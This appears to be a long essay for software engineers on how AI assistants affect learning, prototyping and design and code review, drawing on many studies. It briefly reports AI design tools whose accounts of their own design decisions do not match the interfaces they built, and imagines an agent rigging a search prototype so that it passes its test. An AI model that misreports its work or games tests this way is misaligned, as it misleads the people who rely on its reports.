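The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.738). If the scores follow a bell curve, the average AI user did worse than about 77% of the people who worked without AI. If the assistant made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in only about one in a hundred such trials (p = 0.010). But each group had 26 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and a rough 95% interval for d runs from 0.2 to 1.3.

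The paper describes the gap as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 points is about 15%. Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% and 67% in its text, but about 50% and 65% in the description of its chart. The chart matches the point difference, so the gap is probably 15 percentage points. Either way, the group with AI scored about a quarter lower than the group without it.

The AI group finished in about 23 minutes on average, compared with 25 for the group without AI, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.391). However, four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it, so the assistant seems to have helped people finish.

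In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group was significantly faster but did much worse on the quiz. Screen recordings showed people without AI losing time on ordinary Python syntax that had nothing to do with Trio. Shen and Tamkin added hints about that syntax to the main study, where the AI group's time advantage was much smaller. This suggests that the hints removed some of the advantage. Engineers don't get such hints at work, so an assistant may well save them more time there, partly on details they weren't trying to learn.

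In the main study, the gap was largest on the debugging questions. The median AI user met one error during the tasks, compared with three for people without AI. Many errors were typing mistakes, but some involved the central ideas of asynchronous programming. For example, if a Python programmer calls an asynchronous function but forgets to write "await", the function never runs and Python prints a warning. Somebody who works out what the warning means has learned one of the concepts in the quiz. Shen and Tamkin think that AI users learned less partly because they met fewer errors of this kind. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the number of errors to test it.

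### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
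| Conceptual questions | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated debugging | Kept asking the assistant to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

Weighted by group size, the top three groups averaged 69% and the bottom three averaged 33%. The half of these AI users in the top groups did about as well as the people without AI, so the half in the bottom groups account for the whole gap.

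In both delegation and generation followed by comprehension, the assistant wrote the code, but people in the second group then asked questions about it. They spent four and a half minutes longer than those who delegated and scored more than twice as high. There were only two of them, though, so one person having a bad day would have changed their average considerably.

Chance decided who had the assistant, but the participants decided how to use it, so the table can't show that a pattern caused a score. The people who kept asking for debugging help may have learned little because they did so, or they may have asked because they found Trio hardest. Those who asked only about concepts may have been strong enough programmers to need nothing else. Shen and Tamkin also defined the patterns after watching what people did, and six groups this small will differ somewhat by luck. (The table covers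 24 of the 26 AI users, and one of the other two had no recording.)

The instructions probably also affected how people used the assistant. One participant wrote that the time limit had made them spend less time than usual building a mental model and more time getting code. Another felt they had become "lazy" and read the introduction to Trio less closely than they otherwise would have.

### Whether faster work makes up for less learning

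In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the engineer Sean Goedecke thinks it is obvious that people learn less when they delegate, but mainly objects to the paper's finding on speed. Nine of the AI users retyped the assistant's code, and another four mixed retyping with pasting. By Goedecke's reading of the paper's chart, the remaining AI users were 25% faster than the group without AI.

Excluding the retypers after the experiment undoes the random assignment, since they may have been slow workers anyway. But nobody retypes code that an agent has already put in the file, so Goedecke is right that the trial is poor evidence against AI saving time today. His objection doesn't affect the gap in quiz scores. The retypers scored no better than the people who pasted, so retyping code doesn't seem to help people learn it.

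Goedecke also argues that companies pay engineers to ship software rather than to learn. This is a good argument for delegating a task when finishing it is all that matters. It is weaker when an engineer must check code the assistant writes with the same tool for years, because what the engineer doesn't know will then affect what they ship.

Engineers who learn less from each task could still learn more overall if they complete more tasks. If they learn 75% as much per task, as Goedecke imagines, they would need to complete a third more tasks to break even. In the trial, the AI group's quiz scores, a crude measure of learning, were about 77% of the other group's, so its members would need to do 30% more tasks in the same time to learn as much. They would do about 9% more at their measured speed, but 33% more at Goedecke's speed, if that means taking a quarter less time, and would then learn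 roughly as much as the other group.

This calculation probably overstates the case for AI, because the scores include things that people already knew or guessed. Someone who delegates ten tasks may also fail to learn the same thing each time, such as how to find the cause of an error. Goedecke doesn't claim to know whether doing more tasks makes up for learning less from each, and suspects that nothing really replaces working through code by hand.

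Goedecke finds the trial's use of GPT-4o odd, since Anthropic had much better models. GPT-4o could already solve both tasks, so a stronger model wouldn't have improved the finished code by much, but it might have explained Trio better or left people with even fewer errors to learn from. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further because they require less of the user, but their trial didn't test agents.

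### When assistants improve learning

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result from a similar set-up. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, through a ChatGPT account running GPT-4o. Everyone then took a test without AI.

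Students without access to AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and access raised this by 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. Some students broke the rules during this test, and the gain falls to 0.15 standard deviations without those who admitted it. On a second test a week later, the gain was 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations. This result is less certain statistically (p = 0.068), but nobody broke the rules during that test.

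The two trials' results may differ because participants had different goals. Shen and Tamkin told people to work fast and paid them a flat fee. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and gave them lottery tickets for correct answers. Of the students who used AI, 61% used it only to support their own work, mostly by asking for explanations, and just 9% only had it do the work for them. The essays that this 9% produced with AI scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without access, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. The trials also covered different subjects, and recalling facts about gene editing isn't the same as finding a bug.

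Contractor and Reyes describe two other programming trials, by Lehmann and colleagues, in which German university students practised Python with or without ChatGPT and then took a test without it. The ChatGPT groups scored 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations higher, but with 107 and 69 students, neither difference was statistically significant. Kazemitabaar and colleagues studied 69 beginners aged 10 to 17. Those given OpenAI's Codex, an early coding model, did far better during training but scored about the same as the others on a test straight afterwards. Across the 14 earlier experiments that Contractor and Reyes combined, in subjects from mathematics to medicine, access to AI raised unaided scores by an average of 0.19 standard deviations. Using AI therefore doesn't always lead to a loss like the one with Trio.

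A better test of Shen and Tamkin's six patterns is to randomly assign how people use the assistant. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of this kind by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand secondary school mathematics students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable loss in the exam. The hints seem to have prevented the harm, but they didn't make students better than those who had practised alone.

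Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that steered learners towards different uses of the same tool. In four, encouraging people to use it as a tutor raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations. In the fifth, students learned no more from a specially structured tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. This is fairly good evidence that how people use an assistant matters, although good advice doesn't always change what they learn.

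The benefit may also take time to appear. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) compared two tutors for programming students, one that engaged them in reflective dialogue and one that helped them improve their prompts. Students with the reflective tutor initially did worse on their tasks than the other group. By the third session they were doing as well as the other group and learning more.

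The choice of exercises matters too. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, ran a five-month Python course in Taipei and analysed the results of 770 secondary school students. Everyone had a chatbot that avoided giving answers until the student had made a substantial effort. Half the students worked through a fixed series of problems. For the other half, software chose the difficulty of each problem, based partly on the student's conversations with the chatbot. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam taken without AI. Since both groups had the chatbot, the trial doesn't show whether the chatbot helped.

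AI tutors can now be about as good as human ones, at least for some subjects. *StudentBench* (2026) found equivalent learning gains from the two among students preparing for the GRE, an American exam for postgraduate applicants. The study excluded sessions in which students made little effort, answered too quickly or kept switching to other browser tabs, so its result applies to people who are trying to learn. Engineers will find it harder to make that effort when they have a release due.

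### Trying alone first

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn more when they work on a problem before asking for help. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles that required putting six objects in the right order. They first worked alone, then spent 20 minutes on puzzles during which two of the three groups could ask for help, then worked alone again. Each request for help revealed the correct position of one object and lowered the participant's score by a fraction of a point. The helper was simulated and always right.

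People without access to help improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute between the first and last stages, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.32 for those with cheap help. The evidence for a difference between the no-help and cheap-help groups is weak, since the result passed a lenient test (one-sided p < 0.10) but would have failed the usual one.

The number of requests for help didn't predict how much people improved, but the share of time they spent working before asking did. An extra minute of working alone, out of the 20, was associated with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers in the final stage. People decided for themselves when to ask, so determination may explain both the waiting and the learning. The helper also revealed parts of the answer without explaining anything, so using it was more like delegating than like Maganti's conversation about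 pretty printing.

A longer study, *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), followed 10,419 users of Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where people practise programming problems and compete for a rating. It doesn't record who uses AI, so Yao looked for patterns that AI use might produce: solving more problems at the first attempt, needing fewer attempts overall and making fewer quick retries after a failure.

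Most users had never reached the finals of either of the two large student contests that ban AI. In this group, a one-standard-deviation stronger tendency towards these habits was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference of roughly 6% of the average gain. Among users who had reached those finals, there was no significant link. In one of the contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest, competitors who had started in the AI era and shifted further towards these habits tended to be on higher-scoring teams (p = 0.055). Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds select people who use AI to support their practice and exclude those who use it to avoid practising.

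This fits the experiments but is weak evidence by itself. The timing of the shift in habits doesn't closely match the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, and the shift was smallest on the easiest problems, where AI should have helped most, so something other than AI may explain part of it. The difference between the two groups of users is also sensitive to who stopped using the site, and Yao treats the results as descriptive.

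### A procedure for learning a tool

An engineer who only needs to finish a task can delegate it to the assistant, check the result and skip the steps below. For an engineer who wants to learn the technology, the evidence supports using the assistant mostly for explanations and practicing by hand. Nobody has tested the following steps as a whole.

An engineer learning a new tool can ask the assistant for the five or six ideas the tool depends on, compared with something they already know, and for the page of the official documentation that covers each. In the Python library Trio, one such idea is the nursery, a block of code that starts several jobs and doesn't finish until they all have. The documentation matters because the model may have learned from an older version of the library.

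Before running an example, the engineer writes down what they expect the code to do. Suppose the recipe page requests likes, comments and the cook's profile in one Trio nursery, and the comments system fails while the other two are still replying. If nothing handles the error, Trio cancels the other two requests and the page gets none of the three, though a beginner might expect only the comments to be missing. Code with this flaw would pass every test in which all three systems reply, so an engineer also needs to know this to check an assistant's work.

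The engineer can write a small version, and twenty lines that start three pretend requests with different delays are enough. The engineer shouldn't copy these lines from the assistant, but can freely ask it about syntax unrelated to the new tool, as participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot would have liked to.

When something breaks, an engineer learning a new technology can first debug alone by reading the error message, guessing the cause and testing the guess. If they have made no progress after about ten minutes, they can ask the assistant for a hint about the cause, not for corrected code. Ten minutes is arbitrary, but a limit keeps them from spending the whole afternoon on a small mistake such as a missing bracket.

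**Testing without the tool.** The next day, the engineer explains the main concepts from memory, predicts what an unfamiliar program will do and looks for a bug in another. The assistant can write the programs in advance if the engineer tells it to withhold the answers, and the engineer can settle most disputes about the answers by running the programs. The test is worth repeating a week later, because in Contractor and Reyes's experiment even the scores of students who had studied without AI fell from 56.9% to 50% in that time.

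An engineer who only wants to be able to check the assistant's work can skip writing code and practice predicting what code will do and finding planted bugs. Under a deadline, an engineer can have the assistant write the code, then spend five minutes asking it why the code works and how it could fail. Only two people did something like this in Shen and Tamkin's trial, but it takes little effort to try. Claude Code and ChatGPT also have learning modes, and an engineer can ask any assistant to give hints and wait for an attempt before showing a solution.

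### Signs that learning has stopped

The clearest sign that an engineer is relying on the assistant instead of learning is a change in what they ask. Early questions tend to be about why something works, while later ones may only be requests to write or fix code. The four people in the trial whose requests changed this way mastered none of the concepts in the second task. Pasting an error message into the chat before reading it is another sign. So is working with a new tool for a whole day without errors, which usually means someone or something else is solving the problems.

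One sign that an engineer isn't learning a new technology is that they need as much help from the assistant with the fifth task as with the first. An engineer who is learning should be able to start a familiar kind of task without the assistant, even if they get stuck later. They should also be able to predict what deleting a particular line would do. If they can't, they may not understand the generated code well enough to change it safely.

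Engineers' own sense of how much they have learned is a less reliable guide. The juniors Bastos and Ribeiro interviewed felt more capable with AI but felt less ownership of the results. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students with AI learned more than the others but rated their knowledge about the same as the others did. In the puzzle study, people's performance with help overstated how well they later did alone. An engineer who suspects a problem can redo a small part of yesterday's work without the assistant.

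## Building prototypes to compare options

An engineer can understand two designs thoroughly and still not know which people will find easier to use. Building a prototype of each and watching people try them can show which is easier, but until recently most teams had time to build only one. Hartmann (2026), in *The Systems Paper is Dead. Long Live the Systems Paper*, writes that undergraduates now come to meetings with prototypes they built with a coding agent in a few days. A few years ago, the same work would have taken a graduate student a semester. Hartmann therefore wants researchers to build families of prototypes and compare them.

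A small trial in *AI Prototyper* (2026) gives some idea of the change in speed. Eleven computing students each had 45 minutes to design up to four simple phone screens, such as a login page. The five who used an AI plug-in finished all 20 of their screens, while the six who worked by hand finished 13 of 24.

The early adopters whose writings Ververs and colleagues studied used this speed to compare approaches. They had agents prototype several and then picked the most promising.

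### What extra options are worth

Suppose the recipe website wants to help readers find a recipe they liked a week ago. The team measures a design's quality by the share of readers who manage it. The designs it might build average 60%, and their quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation, σ, of 10 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

If the team builds one design, it can expect 60%. If it builds *n* designs and uses the best, it can expect to beat the average by *e_n* × σ, where *e_n* is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. *e_n* is about 0.56 for two designs, 0.85 for three and 1.16 for five, so the best of five should reach about 71.6%.

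That figure is too optimistic, partly because the designs will have things in common. If few readers want to cook the same recipe twice, every design will do badly. We can split each design's quality into a part that all the designs share and a part of its own:

*quality = average + σ × (√ρ × shared part + √(1−ρ) × own part)*

Here ρ is the correlation between the qualities of any two designs, and each part is a draw from a standard bell curve. Choosing between the designs can't improve the shared part, so the expected gain shrinks to √(1−ρ) × *e_n* × σ.

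The team also has to work out which design is best, and its test will be imperfect. Let *r* be the correlation between the designs' test scores and their own parts. If *r* is 0.6, a design that scores one standard deviation above the others is on average only 0.6 standard deviations better. The full formula is

*expected gain = r × √(1−ρ) × e_n × σ.*

With five designs, ρ = 0.5 and *r* = 0.6, the gain is 0.6 × 0.71 × 1.16 = 0.49σ, or about 4.9 points. If *r* is zero, the team is choosing at random and gains nothing, no matter how many designs it builds.

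| Designs | Unrelated designs, perfect ranking | ρ = 0.5, perfect ranking | ρ = 0.5, r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.6 points | 4.0 points | 2.4 points |
| 3 | 8.5 points | 6.0 points | 3.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points | 8.2 points | 4.9 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points | 10.9 points | 6.5 points |

In the last column, the second design adds 2.4 points, the third adds 1.2 and the fifth adds less than 0.6. If an extra prototype takes so much work that only a gain of 2 points would justify it, the team should build two. If an agent reduces the work enough that a gain of half a point would justify it, the team should build five.

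But an agent doesn't make it easier to find readers to test the designs. Hartmann expects evaluation to become the bottleneck wherever people can't automate it, and the formula supports this. If 27 readers try each design, luck alone moves a design's score by about 9 points, while the real differences between the designs are about 7 points, so *r* is about 0.6. With 5 readers per design, *r* falls to about 0.3, and with 100 it rises to about 0.8.

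Testing five designs on 27 readers each takes 135 readers. If the team tests ten designs on the same 135 readers, the expected gain rises only from 4.9 points to 5.1. If the team also doubled the number of readers, the gain would reach 6.5.

When a computer can do the testing, the team can compare many more options. An agent could write a dozen ways of counting likes and time each with a million records. The correlation *r* between those timings and actual speed would be close to 1. However, the test measures only speed, and the fastest design may be the hardest to change.

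The formula assumes that every design has the same expected quality and spread, that every pair has the same correlation, and that *r* stays the same as the number of designs grows. It also assumes that the first idea is no better than average, but an experienced engineer's first idea may well be better, in which case building the others adds less. On the other hand, the formula leaves out what the team learns by comparing designs and the chance to combine the best features of two.

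### Whether an assistant's options differ

If an assistant produces five versions of one idea, the team has little to choose between. In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) had 24 models each solve 1,000 programming problems 50 times, then estimated the effective number of different algorithms in each set of correct solutions. Human solutions averaged 14.3, compared with 4.8 for the most varied model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. The human solutions came from many programmers, though, so one engineer working alone would probably also score well below 14.3.

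The models did much better when Jangra and Muresan repeatedly asked for a solution that differed from earlier ones. The best of the three models they tested this way reached about 70% of the human score on problems with at least 25 correct solutions from both humans and the model. Asking for something different helped more than using many models. With equal numbers of solutions, the best model from that test scored 8.8, while ordinary answers pooled from all 24 models scored 6.7. Most of the models were open-weight and weaker than those most engineers use for daily work.

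*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) seems to point the other way. In that study, C++ programs from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, compared with 0.55 for programs from different models, and the prompting strategy made little difference. But programs from different models differed mostly in the surface of the code, while Jangra and Muresan were looking for different algorithms. Changing the prompting strategy also doesn't necessarily mean asking for something new.

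AI models' interface designs also tend to resemble one another. Rusia, Bhole and colleagues (2026) gave 15 leading models 160 design briefs in *Design Creativity Bench* and scored how different the designs were on a scale from 0 to 1. Designs by different models for the same brief differed by 0.59 on average, while a model's design and a human's differed by 0.76. When two briefs had the same goal but were for different industries, each model's two designs differed by 0.58 on average, compared with 0.90 for the human designs.

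GPT-6 Astra's designs differed most from those of competing models but varied least between industries. A team that uses only GPT-6 Astra may get designs that look unusual but closely resemble one another.

Rusia and colleagues didn't ask the models for variety, while the human designers could browse galleries for inspiration. The researchers also work for Kombai, which sells AI tools for interface design. They didn't measure how much human designers differ from one another on the same brief, so their study can't show that five designers would give a team more choice than five models.

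Similar designs can still be good. A settings page, for example, probably should look like other settings pages. Every model met more than 90% of the requirements in the briefs, and the best met 99.2%, slightly more than the human designers. In *Usable but Conventional* (2026), AI-generated prototypes also followed conventional patterns, and people found them less enjoyable and interesting than human-designed ones.

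Some researchers think the evidence that models give similar answers is overstated. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2025 that models form an "Artificial Hivemind" when they answer open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) points out that two answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary even if their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs still passed Jiang and colleagues' similarity threshold.

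This explains only some of the effect, since pairs in the original study passed the threshold two to three times as often. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors about time, 80.5% of the answers included a river. But they also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, as Jangra and Muresan found for code.

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that, across models released between 2024 and 2026, answers from the same model became more alike over time, but answers from different models did not. Asking models from two companies may therefore be a better use of time than asking one model twice, although explicitly asking for a different approach probably matters more.

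None of these similarity scores can be used as ρ in the formula, because they measure how alike the designs are, not how closely their quality is related. Similar designs are usually similarly good, but a small difference can matter a great deal, for example by determining whether readers notice the save button.

### Getting stuck on the first idea

People may also stop looking for alternatives once they see a polished design. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the UI of GenUI*, watched 24 designers and product managers use two tools for 20 minutes each in August 2025. Google's Stitch turned a written request straight into a polished design. MindSpan, which Chen and colleagues built for the study, first described a range of choices in words and later drew rough sketches of the ones people selected.

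Nobody using Stitch started over with a new request to pursue a different design, and participants mostly adjusted details such as fonts and colours. Their median rating for being able to explore a wide range of directions was 2 out of 7 with Stitch and 4.5 with MindSpan. The tools also differed in how people entered their ideas and how finished the results looked, so the order of work may not explain the whole gap.

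Participants liked MindSpan's choices but were disappointed by its rough sketches. Fourteen said polished designs suited their work better, for instance because they could show them to colleagues. But older research suggests that polished images make designers fixate more than rough sketches do. Experiments on whether generative AI itself increases fixation have had contradictory results, according to the review in *Inkspire* (2025).

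In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay, 2026), 20 students solved some programming problems with GitHub Copilot running GPT-4.1 and others without it. With the assistant, the students spent less time coming up with ideas, and their solutions to algorithmic problems were 44.9% closer together, although only two of the problems allowed this comparison. The assistant had no significant effect on the variety of solutions to open-ended design problems.

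The students also produced more correct solutions with the assistant (32 of 40) than without it (18 of 40). For a routine problem, correctness matters far more than variety. Students who thought of the approach themselves and used the assistant to write or check the code produced more varied solutions than those who relied on it for the approach. But the students chose how to use the assistant, so those who thought of their own approach may have had more ideas to begin with.

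Seeing several options together probably helps. *Mylar* (2026) summarises earlier research in which comparing alternatives sharpened people's criticism and led them to more varied ideas. Those studies predate today's agents, but the benefit came from the comparison, so it should still apply when an agent builds the prototypes.

### From a question to an answer

Li and Lin (2025), in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams*, interviewed 22 people who make software products and found a common sequence of thinking up an idea, generating it, debugging it and reviewing it. They also found that producing a design quickly conflicted with reflecting on whether it was the right thing to design. Teams can protect that reflection by doing some of it before the agent starts.

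**A team should write down its question and when to stop.** The recipe team's question could be "Which design helps the most readers find a recipe they liked a week ago?" The team could stop after three days of building four designs and one test with 27 readers per design. If the two best designs finish within 10 points of each other, the team will take the one that is easier to maintain, because a gap that small could easily be luck.

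Exploration can go on for a long time when there is no specific question to answer. In *Eight years of wanting, three months of building with AI*, Maganti describes spending weeks on designs suggested by AI. The work felt productive at the time, but the designs didn't hold up under scrutiny. A deadline might have ended the search sooner, though it wouldn't have produced a good design.

To vary the approaches deliberately, engineers can write down their own ideas before asking the assistant for any, so that its first answer doesn't limit them. They can then use an ordinary chat assistant to copy MindSpan's method, in which a model generates 15 ideas, identifies the main choices on which they differ, and builds designs from different combinations of those choices.

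For the recipe website, one choice is whether readers save a recipe themselves or the site records it automatically. Another is whether readers look for the recipe or the site sends it to them. The team could try a save button, an automatic history of recipes viewed, a search that handles descriptions like "that soup with the lentils", and a weekly email. Five save buttons in different colours would need as much testing, but the team would learn very little from them.

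Engineers should check that each prototype uses the approach they asked for. When Jangra and Muresan told models to use an approach the models didn't usually take, the solutions matched it only about 35% of the time, up from 15% without the instruction.

**The first prototype should test the riskiest assumption.** Among the assumptions the design can't work without, this is the one most likely to be wrong. For example, a save button for recipes works only if readers can tell, while reading a recipe, that they will want it again. To test this, the team needs a button and a list of saved recipes, but not user accounts or a permanent database. If hardly anyone presses the button, the team can drop the design without building the rest.

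The team should judge the prototype by what it does and ignore the assistant's description of it. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared 120 interfaces from five AI design tools with the tools' own explanations of them. About a quarter of the stated design decisions were missing or incomplete in the interface, rising to about a third in tasks that depended on how the interface behaved. For example, tabs described as working from the keyboard might respond only to a mouse.

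Nobody needs to review a prototype's code line by line. Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, argues strongly for understanding code, but lists proofs of concept among the few kinds of software whose code people needn't read, because such software can tolerate failures. The engineer still has to make sure that the test measures what it is supposed to. An agent might build the search prototype to return the lentil soup whatever the reader types, and the prototype would then score very well even though it doesn't search.

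Half a page is enough to record the question, the designs, the results, the decision and anything the test couldn't show. For instance, a test with twenty-seven readers in a quiet room can't show whether people will use the feature while cooking. This record matters more than the code because somebody will probably suggest the weekly email again next year.

The team deletes the prototype code on a date set in advance but keeps the record, some screenshots and any test cases that describe behaviour it still wants. Maganti threw away a whole first version but expected to reuse many of its more than 500 tests.

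### When the prototype becomes the product

Companies have always been tempted to release prototypes that look finished, and more so now that AI-generated prototypes can take payments and serve real users. Chen and colleagues cite research in which people with a wide range of technical skills expected to build on prototypes they would once have thrown away.

Cito and Bork (2025) write in *Lost in Code Generation* that engineers who built older prototypes generally knew which shortcuts they had taken, such as leaving out checks on user input, but someone who gets a working system from an agent may not know that it contains any.

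One example is Leonel Acevedo, who launched a subscription service without writing any code and soon had paying customers. Then people began bypassing the subscription, using up the service's paid access to other systems, and creating random entries in its database. A prototype can work in every demonstration and still be unfit for release, though one case doesn't establish how often this happens.

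One reply is that a strong agent can now fix these problems, so throwing away working code is a waste. This is partly true. Agents are good at checkable tasks, and much of the work of preparing a prototype for release is checkable once somebody has stated the requirements. An agent can add missing tests and error handling, and try the system under heavy load.

Cito and Bork suggest having an agent propose rules for a person to confirm. Suppose an application calls a paid AI service before checking whether the user has subscribed. The agent traces the steps from the user's request to the paid service and proposes a rule that the subscription check must come first. Once a person confirms that the company wants this, the agent turns the rule into a test, repairs the code and traces the steps again.

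This is still a proposal, and it depends on someone noticing each of the prototype's many accidental decisions before the agent can repair it. The agent can find that the check comes too late, but it can't tell from the code whether the company meant to give new users a free trial.

The same agents have also made it easier to start again. If an agent can make the prototype safe to release in two days, it can probably write a new version from the recorded answer in about the same time. The team would then make the important decisions deliberately instead of searching for them in old code. Starting again is usually the better choice, although repairing makes sense for a small prototype that somebody on the team can explain completely.

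A few rules make it easier to discard a prototype. The team can keep it out of the product's shared code and give it invented data and no access to real accounts or payments. A visible label such as "test version, ends Friday" also helps, because managers and customers see only the interface. If someone wants to keep the code after that date, they should list the decisions it contains and put it through the same reviews as any other change. The team should bring up these rules when somebody first asks for a small fix so that a real customer can use the prototype.

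## Getting a design or a change reviewed

A prototype can show which design readers find easier to use, but it probably won't show what happens when a program crashes halfway through emailing 60,000 readers. Engineers usually find such problems in design or code review. An assistant can do either kind of review in minutes, but the developers Ververs and colleagues studied still hold people accountable for the result.

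### Asking for objections instead of a plan

An engineer can ask an assistant to write a plan, or to criticise one the engineer has already written. Criticism is easier to use safely. Suppose the assistant objects that readers will get the same email twice if the program restarts. The engineer can restart a test version to see whether that happens. If the objection is wrong, the engineer has spent ten minutes and can keep the plan.

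A plan written by the assistant contains dozens of decisions, and the engineer has to notice each one before checking it. In *An LLM-assisted approach to designing software architectures using ADD* (2025), a language model designed an architecture in stages and made reasonable decisions, but the architect still had to review the result of every stage and correct the model.

Criticism from the assistant also has risks. An author who accepts every objection ends up with a plan full of precautions against unlikely events, and has let the assistant design it after all. A short list of objections is only weak evidence that a plan is sound, because the assistant can't spot problems that depend on facts the author left out.

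### A design review from start to finish

Suppose that somebody at the recipe website suggests the weekly email again, and this time the team wants it. (The example and its numbers are invented.) The engineer starts by writing half a page without the assistant's help:

> **Plan.** Every Sunday at 6 pm, a program lists the 60,000 readers who have saved recipes and emails each of them a reminder. When it finishes, it records that the week's emails are done. If it crashes, an engineer restarts it. **Constraints.** The email company accepts 10,000 messages an hour. The site has two engineers, who don't want to run another service. **Rejected option.** Emailing readers after every save would send keen readers several emails a day.

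Without the last two paragraphs, the assistant would probably suggest things the team can't use or has already considered.

The engineer then opens a new conversation, so that earlier messages don't reveal which answer the engineer wants. They ask how the plan could fail, what would lead to each failure, and how to check for it. They also ask the assistant to argue for the strongest alternative as someone who preferred it would.

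| Objection | How the engineer checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| After a crash, a restart emails the same readers again | Stops a test run after 500 messages and restarts it | Correct. The program will record each message as it sends it |
| The last emails arrive at midnight | Divides 60,000 by 10,000, which gives six hours | Correct. The program will start at noon |
| Readers who unsubscribe during the run still get an email | Rereads the plan, in which the program makes its list at the start | Correct. The program will check each reader's setting just before sending |
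| Looking up the saved recipes will overload the database | Times it on a copy of the database | Wrong. It takes 40 seconds |
| The team should consider monitoring | Asks which failure nobody would notice | Too vague at first. The assistant then points out that the email company could refuse every message without stopping the program |

The corrected program can still send one duplicate if it crashes after sending a message but before recording it. No test could determine how many duplicates are acceptable, so the engineer has to decide, and accepts one a week.

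The assistant says the strongest alternative is a separate queue service that holds every message until the email company accepts it. This would handle crashes better, but the engineer rejects it because it breaks the constraint against running another service.

Finally, the engineer records the decision, the objections that changed the plan, the reasons for rejecting the other objections, and what would make the team reconsider. In this example, the team might reconsider the queue if the site begins sending several kinds of email. An assistant can tidy up this record, but the engineer should supply the reasons, since a model can write plausible reasons for almost any choice.

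### Evidence on design review

There is much less evidence on AI review of designs than of code. *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models* (2025) sorts reviewers' questions into four levels of difficulty. It uses language models only for the two easiest levels, and people choose which documents the model sees. Specialists still have to judge whether a team could build and maintain the design.

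*Using LLMs in Software Design* (2026), which combines GitHub data with a survey of practitioners, concludes that models are currently most useful for exploring options and cannot replace design expertise. None of this evidence shows that teams who ask an assistant for objections produce better designs. The main reason to use the procedure above is that objections are easy to check.

Developers may also be discussing designs less. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026 and interviewed another 24. Of those asked to compare their work with the time before AI, 44% agreed that code authors now discuss designs with them less in advance, and 20% disagreed. Interviewees attributed this to how quickly a design can now be built and tried out.

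The reviewer may then first see the design in the finished change, when correcting it takes much more work than rewriting a paragraph. In the same survey, 71% said their code reviews had shifted towards broader questions such as design and intent.

### How often developers act on AI comments

Studies of AI code review usually measure how often developers act on its comments, but they define acting on a comment differently. Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, checked whether later edits addressed each comment. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, counted how often developers adopted the replacement code that reviewers proposed.

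*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied developers' replies to CodeRabbit, a popular review agent. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) counted the comments that developers marked as resolved.

| Study | What counted as success | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A later edit addressed the comment | 0.9–19.2%, depending on the tool | 60% |
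| Zhong and colleagues | The author adopted the proposed code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer replied and accepted the comment | 36.4% of comments with replies | Not measured |
| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the comment as resolved | 54.8–72.9%, depending on the tool | Not measured |

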